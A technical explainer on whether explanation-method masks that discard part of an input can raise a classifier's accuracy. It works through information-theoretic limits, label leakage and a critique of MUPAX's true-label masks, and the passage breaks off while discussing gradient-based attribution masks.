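# Can an explanation method raise a model's accuracy by discarding part of the input?

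## The claim that less input gives better predictions

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input matters to that output. The parts may be patches of an image, words in a text or entries in a medical record. To check the scores, researchers commonly delete the low-scoring parts and run the model on the rest. Accuracy usually falls somewhat, as one would expect when the model has less information. A few papers, however, report that the model classifies more accurately from the remaining parts than from the whole input.

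Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues (2025) make the claim most directly in *MUPAX*, which presents an attribution method of the same name. They write that masking with other methods typically lowers performance, whereas theirs "not only preserves but actually enhances model accuracy", without any change to the model itself. They suggest that the method removes spurious cues the model had come to rely on, but add that the effect needs further investigation.

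### From scores to a mask

An attribution method divides the credit for a prediction among the $d$ parts of the input by assigning each part a number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the ways of computing these numbers and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. The methods also disagree a good deal. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, cited in the survey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

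*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, and illustrated it with a photograph of a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network, an image classifier, gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME divides such a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and records the probability of one chosen class each time. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to these probabilities, counting the least altered copies of the picture most. Each patch's score is its weight in that sum. For "electric guitar" the fretboard scored high, which makes the mistake understandable. The scores for "Labrador" are computed separately, because an attribution of this kind is always for one class, which someone has to choose before the computation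 starts.

Text works the same way. Suppose a model labels the hotel review "The room was clean but the staff were rude" as negative, and the scores for "negative" are +0.6 for "rude", +0.1 for "but", −0.3 for "clean" and roughly zero for the other six words. A mask is in effect a string of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the input to keep and which to discard, and more than one mask can be made from these scores.

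A common rule is to keep a fixed share of the parts. The top third by absolute score is "clean", "but" and "rude". The top third by signed score is "but", "rude" and some filler word, which leaves out "clean", the evidence for the other side. Another rule is to keep every word that scores above a threshold, so the number of words kept varies from review to review. A threshold of, say, 0.05 keeps only "but" and "rude" here. With images, researchers often score and remove patches rather than single pixels. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels, cut into squares of 8 by 8, has 256 patches, so its mask is 256 yes-or-no decisions.

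Most models need an input of fixed size, so removed features must be replaced with other values, which is called imputation. Common choices are zeros, grey, noise and the average value. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, ran their tests with three kinds of replacement: the mean of the missing feature, values copied from random training cases, and values inferred from the remaining features. They added the inferred values because cruder methods can create impossible patients, such as one with anemia and a normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood).

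### Masked accuracy

Masked accuracy is the accuracy of a model that sees only the kept parts. Write $s_j$ for the mask of test case $j$, $m(x_j, s_j)$ for the input after masking and filling, and $f$ for the class that the model predicts. On $N$ cases with correct answers $y_j$,

$$A_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(m(x_j, s_j)) = y_j\big],$$

which is simply the share of cases that the model gets right. The ordinary accuracy, $A_{\text{full}}$, comes from the same formula with nothing removed. The claim is that $A_{\text{masked}}$ can exceed $A_{\text{full}}$.

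Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If masking corrects 35 of the 100 errors and spoils 20 of the 900 correct answers, accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. Any gain therefore comes from correcting the model's errors, and an explanation of the gain must show how the masking procedure came to remove the misleading parts in those particular cases. The formula also doesn't specify whether $s_j$ depends on the input alone or on both the input and the answer.

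A single mask size doesn't show much, so Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, plot performance as they vary the share of the input kept. Their inclusion curve shows performance with only the top $n$% of parts kept, for $n$ from 0 to 100. They measure performance by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so confidence counts as well as correctness. Lundberg and colleagues use a similar test that keeps only the features with the largest absolute scores and measures accuracy. On either measure, a good attribution method should make the curve rise early. The claim that less input gives better predictions is stronger, because it requires the curve to be higher somewhere below 100% than at 100%.

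### Frozen, retrained and jointly trained models

The same gain means different things depending on which model receives the masked input.

A frozen model is trained on whole inputs and then tested on masked ones without further training. The gains in *MUPAX* are of this kind. This approach tests the same model one wanted to explain, but it introduces distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data. A network that has never seen a photograph full of black squares may respond to the squares. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) includes a control for this. One run masks the 12.5% of image regions that contribute most to the task, and another masks the same number of regions at random. Masking the task regions lowered accuracy more than random masking in all but one pairing of dataset and model, so the presence of masked regions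 does not by itself explain the whole drop. The same comparison would be useful wherever masking is reported to improve accuracy.

Retraining gets a model used to masked inputs before the test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the standard procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the parts of each input by estimated importance, removes a share of them, and trains a new model on the result, repeating the training five times for each method and each share removed. However, the new model is no longer the one that needed explaining, and it can learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing parts. Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out of their benchmark because they thought it could mislead in certain situations. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues instead train one additional model on inputs with parts removed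 at random, so that it gets used to missing parts but cannot learn the pattern that any particular attribution method leaves.

In the joint setting, a selector learns which parts of the input to keep while a predictor learns to classify from those parts. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines several methods built this way. Another, more recent method, from *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026), trains a mask generator alongside an image classifier and fills the removed regions with noise matched to the picture. The classifier learns from both masked and unmasked copies. On all five tasks, accuracy with masked images was lower than that of an ordinary network with whole images, by 0.56 percentage points for abdominal ultrasound and by 8.43 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs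 in a hundred classes.

Their ablation study, which drops one ingredient of the training at a time, is perhaps more informative. Training includes a penalty that forces the generator to hide much of the picture. Without that penalty, the masks turned almost uniformly white, meaning they kept nearly everything, and masked accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 67.19% to 74.92%. Discarding input therefore gave this system no advantage when it was trained to minimize its errors, at least on pictures like those in its training set.

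### Shortcuts and the hope of repair

The qualification about familiar pictures matters because of shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses the word for the decision rule built on such a cue, describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. A test set drawn at random from the same hospitals could not have exposed this, since the token works there too.

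*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written commands, states the definition precisely. In the training data, an irrelevant visual cue $Z$ gives information about the task $T$, written $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$. The test then pairs the cue for one task with the command for another, so a system that relies on the cue attempts the wrong task. The equivalent test for the X-rays would put the token of a hospital with few pneumonia cases on scans of patients who have the disease.

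If an attribution method could find a misleading token and remove it, explanations could be used to repair models. There is evidence that something like this can work. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurs in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. A version trained after people had removed many such words scored only 88.6% on the held-out messages, but it scored 69.0% on a new collection of 1,638 web pages, where the original scored 57.3%. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning also improved the original classifier by marking suspect words in LIME's explanations. Each worker spent 3.6 minutes on average,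 so a classifier that went through three rounds, each with a different worker, took just under eleven minutes of human effort.

Later work builds the explanation into training. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) reports higher accuracy for image models trained so that their attributions fall on the labelled object, but cautions that this overlap does not prove the model relies on the object. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) likewise finds that training guided by masks works better than training without them.

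All of these repairs change the model, and in the newsgroup case a person decided which words were suspect. A gain like the one *MUPAX* reports would need neither retraining nor human judgment. A user would explain the prediction, keep only the part of the input that the explanation marks as important, and get a better answer. This would be useful in medicine, where retraining is expensive and errors are serious.

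A false gain would do harm in the same places. For most models, there are no known correct explanations to check against, so researchers often use masked accuracy to judge which attribution method is better. A method that raises the score by some trick then ranks above methods that don't use it, and people will act on its explanations. Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted passages of a patient's notes. If the highlighting favors whatever supports the predicted outcome, the clinician misses the findings that count against it.

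### Three questions behind one number

A rise in masked accuracy raises at least three questions, and a favorable answer to one doesn't guarantee a favorable answer to the others.

One question is whether the mask is faithful to the model, meaning that it shows what the model used. The pneumonia classifier used the hospital token, so a mask that kept the token and hid the lungs would be faithful, however poor the classifier. A mask that kept the lungs instead would be unfaithful, even though a radiologist would prefer it.

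Whether the kept part is good evidence about the world is a separate matter. Jethani and colleagues state the aim of selection as finding a smallest set of parts $S$ for which

$$F(y \mid x_S) = F(y \mid x),$$

so that the kept parts support the same probabilities for the answer $y$ as the whole input does. They note that $F$ can stand either for the population from which the data come or for a trained model. The formula looks the same in both cases, but with the population in it the question is about pneumonia, and with the model in it the question is about the classifier. Even the population needs specifying. In the original hospitals the token is real, if indirect, evidence of disease, and in a new hospital it is worth nothing.

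The remaining question is whether masking raises accuracy in practice, on inputs people actually encounter and with masks made without the correct answer. In the results of Formby and colleagues, the effect depended heavily on the inputs. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, their masks lowered accuracy by 2.20 points. When they pasted the objects onto backgrounds drawn from ten stock scenes, the masked images scored 59.97% and the ordinary network 57.23%. Their own network scored 57.31% without the mask, so nearly all of the gain came from hiding pixels at test time rather than from the different training. Pasted backgrounds are an artificial change, but in this case less input gave better predictions, and the mask did not depend on the correct answer.

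If a model already made the best possible use of the whole input, removing part of it could not improve its accuracy. A rise in accuracy therefore points to a flaw in the model, outside help or a fault in the measurement. The method may use the correct answer to choose the mask, which then passes information about that answer to the model. *MUPAX*, for example, ranks trial masks by their error against the true label. The pattern of holes may also reveal the class regardless of what the remaining pixels show, which is how Jethani and colleagues could obtain 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits from a single selected pixel. The mask may remove a shortcut that no longer works, or a distractor, meaning irrelevant content that still changes the model's output. The researchers may have tried many settings on the test set and kept the best, or had luck with a small test set. Finally, a frozen model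 may respond to the holes themselves in a way that happens to raise its test accuracy.

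## When losing input can help a predictor, and when it cannot

The argument that an ideal model cannot gain from losing input shows which assumptions must fail before masking can raise accuracy. Each step is easier to check on a problem small enough to work out by hand.

### Two cues and a coin

The label $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The predictor doesn't see the coin. It sees two cues, which also take the values 0 and 1. Cue $A$ agrees with the label 80% of the time and cue $B$ 60% of the time. Given the label, whether one cue is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Four situations can then arise:

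| Cue A | Cue B | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 48% |
| right | wrong | 32% |
| wrong | right | 12% |
| wrong | wrong | 8% |

The predictor can detect only whether the cues agree. They agree in 56% of cases, and their common value is then right 48 times out of 56, or 86% of the time. When they disagree, $A$ is right 32 times out of 44, or 73% of the time. The best guess is $A$'s value either way, so the ideal accuracy is 80%.

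Cue $B$ never changes the ideal guess, but it moves the probability that $A$ is right from 80% up to 86% or down to 73%. Without $B$, an ideal predictor loses no accuracy, but its log-likelihood gets slightly worse, because $B$ adds about 0.02 bits to the 0.28 that $A$ provides alone. Whether a mask appears harmful can therefore depend on whether we measure accuracy or log-likelihood.

### The data processing inequality

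Let $X$ be the whole input, $S$ the mask and $X_S$ the kept values. Suppose that a selector computes $S$ from $X$ alone. Then the pair $(X_S, S)$ is a function of $X$, and a predictor with the whole input can imitate any predictor $g$ that works from the pair. It computes the mask, applies it, and gives whatever answer $g$ would give. The imitation is exactly as accurate as $g$. The ideal predictor on $X$ chooses the most probable class for every input, so it is at least as accurate as the imitation:

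$$\max_g P\big(g(X_S, S) = Y\big) \;\le\; \max_h P\big(h(X) = Y\big).$$

A mask with some randomness in it changes nothing, as long as the randomness has no connection with the label once $X$ is known. In symbols, the masked input $Z$ must satisfy $p(z \mid x, y) = p(z \mid x)$. Under this condition the data processing inequality holds, a standard result of information theory:

$$I(X;Y) \ge I(Z;Y).$$

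Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing $X$ cannot add information about $Y$.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the accuracy version for two classes in a way that shows where a loss comes from. The error of the ideal classifier is

$$\frac12 - \frac12 \sum_x \big|P(Y{=}1, x) - P(Y{=}0, x)\big|.$$

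Removing a part merges the inputs that differ only in that part, which adds together the differences inside the absolute value bars. Differences of opposite sign partly cancel when added. With the two cues, the difference is +0.20 when both cues show 1, +0.10 when only $A$ does, −0.10 when only $B$ does, and −0.20 when neither does. The absolute values sum to 0.60, which gives an error of 20%. Removing $B$ merges cases whose differences have the same sign, so the sums are +0.30 and −0.30 and the error stays at 20%. Removing $A$ merges cases whose differences have opposite signs, so the sums are +0.10 and −0.10 and the error doubles to 40%.

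In the inequality, the mask is part of what the predictor receives. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, likewise define an explanation as the mask together with the kept values, and note that the input determines both. They imagine a selector that sees a patient's full record and keeps the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the hair color when a common cold is more likely. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, yet a predictor that has learned the rule is as accurate as the ideal classifier on the full record. They call this encoding, meaning that the choice of kept parts carries predictive information beyond their values. The predictor still can't beat the ideal classifier, because a selector that doesn't see the true diagnosis can encode only what the record already supports.

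The limit concerns information about the label, and it leaves open whether a mask is faithful to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) gives an example in which the label is a copy of one of two coin-flip features. An attribution method selects the feature that matters, and its choice varies with the model and the method. Song, Cha and Seo then replace every choice with a fixed one, which is always the feature the label copies. The fixed choice contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score on the remove-and-retrain benchmark because removing that feature always destroys all information about the label. They also blurred attribution maps with a Gaussian filter on three image datasets. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average benchmark score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

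### Masks made for a class

If the experimenter computes the attribution for the correct answer, the result is a true-label mask. This mask depends directly on $Y$, so the condition behind the inequality no longer holds.

In the example, suppose that the mask keeps whichever cue agrees with the true label. A predictor that follows the cue it receives now fails only when both cues are wrong, and scores 92%. The 12-point gain comes entirely from cases in which $A$ is wrong and $B$ is right, where the mask hides $A$. This is label leakage, because the mask's choice of cue carries information about the true label, while the cues themselves are no more reliable than before.

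Three lemmas in *Don't be fooled* make the point general. Jethani and colleagues state them in terms of probabilities and log-likelihood, not accuracy. Lemma 1 holds that, for some true-label attribution method and some distribution of data, the expected log-likelihood of the correct answer is higher with the top-scoring parts than with the whole input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big].$$

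The proof is an example in which feature $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, feature $x_2$ always equals ½, and the probability that the label is 1 is the average of the two. High values of $x_1$ therefore favor label 1 and low values favor label 0. The mask keeps $x_1$ when it favors the true label. Otherwise, the mask hides $x_1$ and shows the constant $x_2$, which raises the probability of the true label to ½. The probability of the true label rises in some cases and never falls, so its average rises.

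In the same setup, the mask hides contrary evidence in three cases out of eight. With the mask, the predictor is right whenever it receives $x_1$ and guesses whenever it receives $x_2$, which raises its accuracy from 62.5% on the whole input to 81.25%.

Lemma 1 shows only that such a gain is possible. Not every true-label mask leaks, and a gain with such a mask may have other causes. With finite data, a gain over the full input may reflect leakage or estimation error, as Jethani and colleagues point out for their clinical experiments.

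Lemma 2 rules out the same gain for any method that computes its scores from the input alone, whatever the distribution. The proof rewrites the data processing inequality as a statement about expected log-likelihood, comparing the best possible prediction from the whole input with the best possible prediction from the masked input, including the shape of the mask. It then extends the bound to predictors that use the masked input differently, for instance by ignoring the mask's shape, because their expected log-likelihood cannot be higher than that of the best predictor.

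A predicted-label mask, made for the class the model predicts, falls under Lemma 2 because the prediction is a function of the input. It cannot leak an answer the model doesn't have. Lemma 3 shows that it can still mislead by making the predicted class look more probable than it is for some inputs. The proof uses two binary features and three classes. Class 1 is certain when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and has probability 0.5 otherwise, so a perfect model always predicts it. The mask shows $x_1$ when $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2$ otherwise. When both features equal 1, the true probability of class 1 is 0.5, but a reader who sees only $x_1 = 1$ would put it at 0.75. When both equal 0, a reader who sees only $x_2 = 0$ would put the probability at 0.9, but it is again 0.5.

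Accuracy in this example is 70% with or without the mask, since the answer is class 1 either way, but the average probability inferred from the masked inputs is 74%. Similarly, when the cues in the coin example disagree, the probability of $A$'s value given both cues is 73%. A mask that keeps only $A$ raises this to 80% without correcting any errors.

### What has to fail

The argument that masking cannot raise accuracy assumes that the mask depends only on the input, that the predictor is ideal for some population, that the test cases come from that population, and that the test measures accuracy exactly. If masking appears to raise accuracy, at least one of these assumptions is false.

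Measurement error is easy to underestimate. On 100 test cases, a predictor whose true accuracy is 80% scores 84% or more about one time in five.

An imperfect predictor leaves room for a real gain. Suppose a model answers correctly from the cues when they agree, but wrongly follows $B$ in 30% of the disagreements. Its accuracy is

$$0.48 + 0.7 \times 0.32 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 0.74.$$

Removing $B$ makes the model always follow $A$ and restores its accuracy to 80%. In 1,000 cases, this corrects 96 errors and spoils 36 answers that were right by luck. The mask is the same for every input, so it cannot leak any information. This kind of repair cannot raise the model's accuracy above 80%, so a masked accuracy of 92% on a large test would point to information from outside. With real data, however, nobody knows what the limit is.

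A predicted-label mask, which keeps the evidence for the model's own prediction, would not produce this gain. When the model follows $B$ in a disagreement, its prediction is $B$'s value, so the mask keeps $B$ and hides $A$. The model then repeats its mistake, and accuracy stays at 74%. To correct the mistake, the mask has to hide $B$, the input the model followed, so there is some tension between being faithful to a single prediction and improving it. Importance averaged over many inputs could provide a mask that hides $B$ here, because the model follows $A$ in 70% of disagreements and $A$ would rank as more important.

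### Too little data

One reason a model can give weight to a cue it should ignore is that it has to learn the weights from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer study this with two classes that form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, with the same spread and with centers on opposite sides of the origin. Their classifier estimates each center from $N$ training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. As $N$ grows, it converges to the ideal classifier. Before training, Turgeman and Tirer reduce the data to $k$ dimensions in a way that preserves the whole distance between the centers, for example by dropping coordinates in which the classes don't differ.

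In high dimensions the error is approximately

$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\big(\frac{d}{2\mathcal S} + 1\big) + \frac{1}{N^2}\frac{d}{4\mathcal S}}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal S$ measures how well separated the classes are and $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. After the reduction, the same formula applies with $k$ in place of $d$. The dimension appears only in the denominator, as a penalty, because every extra coordinate is one more place for the estimated centers to be off. A smaller dimension therefore gives a smaller error for every finite $N$.

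With $d = 2000$, $k = 1000$, $\mathcal S = 0.5625$ and 500 examples per class, the formula gives an accuracy of 63.7% without the reduction and 67.4% with it. With 5,000 examples per class, the accuracies are 74.0% and 75.5%. As the data increase, both approach the ideal of 77.3% and the gain shrinks to zero.

They also found gains with practical networks. They added noise to the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and cleaned them with a separate denoising network before classification. Cleaning cannot add information about the label to a given noisy image, yet the classifier made fewer errors. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean images outside the classifier's training set, so it added knowledge of what photographs look like. All these classifiers were trained on the processed data, so the results apply more directly to retrained models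 than to frozen ones.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Even with unlimited data, a model may be unable to use everything in its input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the predictor. They start with a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted models, for instance all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is what the best model in the family leaves:

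$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the amount by which the input reduces that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no input at all. If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. With a smaller family it can fail. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. To a program that can only process ordinary language, the encrypted version is worth almost nothing, and decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to the testing of datasets, adds that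 such a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

If a model family contains models that ignore cue $B$, masking $B$ in every input cannot increase the usable information, because the best model for $A$ alone is already available when the input is $A$ and $B$ together. The model that scores 74% was not the best in its family. A mask that varies from input to input could increase the usable information, because choosing the mask may take computation that the predictor cannot do.

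This example borrows a distribution that Puli and colleagues use for a different purpose. The input consists of three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, with a 10% chance of error in both cases, so the ideal accuracy is 90%. A linear predictor, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, can give the best answer for at most seven of the eight input patterns, which limits its accuracy to 80%.

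Suppose a selector reads $c$, keeps $a$ or $b$ accordingly, and sets everything else to zero. The linear predictor can then score 90% by answering 1 whenever $a + b$ exceeds ½. The selector used only the input, the predictor is still linear, and two thirds of the input is gone. The gain is real, but it comes from the selector doing the part of the classification that the predictor couldn't do. *Have We Learned to Explain?*, by Jethani and colleagues, describes the extreme case, in which the selector does all of the classification and encodes the result in its choice of which inputs to keep.

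A fair comparison would therefore test the selector and predictor together against a model that sees the whole input and has their combined capacity. The same caution applies to attribution methods that run the model on hundreds of altered copies of each input, since they also use more computation than an ordinary prediction.

Whether part of the input is useless also depends on the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. It gives the example of a good pseudorandom number generator, whose output comes from a simple rule but which no reasonably fast program can distinguish from noise without the secret seed. By the same reasoning, a part of the input that only lowers a small network's accuracy may be useful to a larger one, so masking it could help the small network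 but hurt the larger one.

### When conditions change

So far, the test cases have come from the same population as the training cases. Suppose instead that cue $B$ agrees with the label 95% of the time in training but later becomes random, while $A$ still agrees 80% of the time throughout. Following $B$ is the best policy on data like the training data, where it scores 95%, but it scores only 50% once $B$ is random. If $B$ is removed from the input, a model that follows $A$ scores 80% in both settings.

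| | Follow B | Remove B and follow A |
|---|---|---|
| B as in training | 95% | 80% |
| B random | 50% | 80% |

The data processing inequality still holds within each row. Once $B$ is random, an ideal predictor for the new conditions would ignore it and score 80% on the whole input. The trained model is ideal for the earlier population instead. Turgeman and Tirer set this case aside as unsurprising, since processing that brings shifted test data closer to the training data should obviously help a classifier that is already trained.

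Removing cue $B$ can raise accuracy even while $B$ is still somewhat useful. A model that follows $B$ is right as often as $B$ agrees with the label, so removal helps as soon as that rate drops below 80%. If $B$ is random in a third of the test cases and the rest are familiar, removal leaves accuracy unchanged. On a test set drawn from the training population, though, the same mask looks like a mistake because it lowers accuracy by 15 points.

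The figure of 80% also assumes that the model learned to use $A$. If $B$ was sufficient in training, the model may have learned little about $A$. If the model is then frozen, masking $B$ removes a bad cue but could leave the model guessing, with 50% accuracy.

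## Masks computed from the correct answer

Label leakage is a plausible explanation for the gains in MUPAX, because its masks depend on the correct answer. The gains can't come from a change of conditions like the one described above, because Dentamaro and colleagues took the training and test cases for each task from the same dataset.

### How MUPAX builds a mask

One of their tasks is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. MUPAX divides each picture into 256 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, draws a random mask, sets the dropped patches to zero and runs the frozen network on the rest. It then computes the error

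$$\mu_s = L\big(f(X^s),\, y_{\text{true}}\big),$$

where $X^s$ is the picture under mask $s$ and $L$ is a loss function that the user chooses. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the picture shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 under some mask, the error is 0.51. If the probability is 0.1, the error is 2.30.

MUPAX tries 2,000 random masks on a picture and accepts the fifth with the lowest error, or about 400. It gives each accepted copy of the picture the weight $1/(\mu+1)$ and averages the copies. At position $\alpha$ the score is

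$$\chi_n(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\mu_c + 1}\, X^c(\alpha).$$

The weights affect the scores less than the acceptance rule does. Accepted masks with errors of 0.1 and 0.5 get weights of 0.91 and 0.67, while a rejected mask contributes nothing. With many masks, a position's score approaches the pixel's value multiplied by the share of accepted masks that keep it and by the average weight of those masks. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its score is zero no matter how much the network relies on it.

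Dentamaro and colleagues don't say how they turn this average into the final mask. In one experiment they keep about 42% of the pixels, so they must apply some cut-off.

They ran the same procedure on music clips, lung scans and head X-rays. For most tasks they report macro F1. This score combines, for each class, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct and the share of that class's examples that the model correctly identifies, then averages the results over all classes.

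| Task | Whole input | MUPAX mask | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten music genres (F1) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.47 (SHAP) |
| Cats and dogs (F1) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 (LIME) |
| COVID-19 on lung CT (F1) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 (Grad-CAM) |
| Landmarks on head X-rays (error in pixels) | 13.8 | 9.3 | 70.3 (Grad-CAM) |

The MUPAX paper describes MUPAX as the only method that improves on the model's performance with the whole input, but in the paper's results SHAP, a widely used attribution method, also does so slightly on music. The comparison is uneven because only MUPAX selects masks by their effect on the error that the test then measures.

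In the landmark task, a network marks ten anatomical points on each X-ray, and a dental radiologist has marked their true positions. MUPAX makes a separate mask for each point, keeping the patches that bring the network's prediction close to the radiologist's mark. The average error fell for nine of the ten points, with the largest drop, from 35.0 to 21.2 pixels, for a point near the ear canal. Using the method on a new patient would require already knowing where the points are.

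### What the convergence theorem proves

The paper emphasizes a theorem that the average $\chi_n$ converges to a fixed value at every position as the number of accepted masks grows. The short proof uses the strong law of large numbers, which applies because the accepted copies are independent draws from a single distribution and every term in the average lies between zero and the original pixel value. By the central limit theorem, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

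Two people who explain the same prediction with enough masks will therefore get nearly the same map. But the theorem doesn't show that the map is faithful to the model, or that masking with it improves accuracy. The proof still holds if $y_{\text{true}}$ is set to the wrong label, in which case the average converges to a map of the patches that make the network give the wrong answer.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many masks are enough. For the lung scans, MUPAX tried 200 masks and would have accepted about 40. A scan of 512 by 512 by 40 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, contains about 20,000 of the blocks that the masks switch on and off. With 40 accepted masks, the share that keep a given block has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Dentamaro and colleagues call the method deterministic, which is true only in the limit of infinitely many masks or when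 the user fixes the random seed.

### The force of selection

Suppose a model gets a picture wrong, and 5% of random masks happen to turn its answer into the right one. These masks may have nothing in common. Among 200 random masks, the chance of finding at least one that works is

$$1 - 0.95^{200} \approx 0.99997.$$

Even if only 1% of masks correct a given error, the chance of finding one is 87% in 200 tries and almost 100% in 2,000. Keeping the best mask for each picture would therefore correct nearly all errors of this kind, even if the masks revealed nothing about the pictures.

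MUPAX averages its accepted masks, so its gain is much smaller. With two classes, the 5% of masks that correct the model's answer all have lower cross-entropy than the rest, so they all fall in the accepted fifth and make up a quarter of it. The other three quarters are the masks that came closest to correcting the answer. The averaged mask may also correct it if the successful masks tend to drop the same patches, because those patches then get less weight in the average. If each mask succeeds for a different reason, averaging mostly cancels their effects.

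An ablation on cats and dogs is consistent with this explanation. When MUPAX accepted the best half of the masks instead of the best fifth, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.71, far below the 0.93 for whole images. In the example above, the same change would reduce the share of accepted masks that work from a quarter to a tenth. Larger patches, of 16 by 16 pixels, also removed the gain, with an F1 of 0.86. Using fewer masks only lowered F1 to 0.94, but the paper gives the reduction as 2,000 to 500 in one place and 50,000 to 5,000 in another, so its size is unclear.

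So the gain depends on strict selection. We can't tell from the ablation whether it also depends on the label, because a looser threshold would blur the map whichever answer was used to compute the error.

### Is it regularization?

Dentamaro and colleagues attribute the gain to removing noise and spurious correlations, which they say acts as a form of "post-hoc regularization". Regularization usually means constraining training to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

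The claim about spurious correlations is hard to reconcile with the test sets, because a shortcut learned from the training data should mostly still work on them. Noise is a more plausible explanation. A model that gives weight to a useless feature can become more accurate when that feature is removed, like the model in the two-cue example that sometimes followed the weaker cue.

However, MUPAX can identify noise or a shortcut only by its effect on the error. For example, the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays revealed the hospital. Masks that keep the token tend to pass when it points to the right diagnosis, because keeping it lowers the error, and masks that hide it tend to pass when it points to the wrong one. The method would therefore remove the token only where it misleads, which requires the correct diagnosis. An ordinary regularizer restrains the model in the same way on every case,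 without using the correct answer to any of them.

One could test the explanation by measuring the error against the model's prediction instead of the true label. This would change nothing when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, MUPAX would accept the masks that make the model most confident in its mistake, much like the predicted-label mask in the two-cue example. With two classes, these are the fifth of masks at the opposite end of the true-label ranking, because the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" sum to 1.

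Most of the gain on cats and dogs and on lung scans would therefore probably disappear if the masks were computed from predicted labels. Dentamaro and colleagues report no such run, so their results don't show how much of the gain is due to leakage. Some of it may also be due to chance, given the size of the test sets.

### Gradient masks that reach 99.9%

A true-label mask can be far more effective when it doesn't rely on random trials. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, compute the mask from the gradient, which measures how a class's score responds to a small change in each pixel. They multiply each gradient by the sign of the pixel, since their pixel values can be negative. They then rescale the results to between 0 and 1 and multiply the image by them. Pixels that raise the score of the chosen class stay bright and the others fade. They repeat the procedure on the masked image.

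In the paper's formula for masked accuracy, the network receives $z \circ \prod_i m_{i,t}$, where $z$ is the image, $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $m_{i,t}$ is the mask from round $i$. The subscript $t$ is the correct label, so the procedure receives the answer before the network classifies the image.

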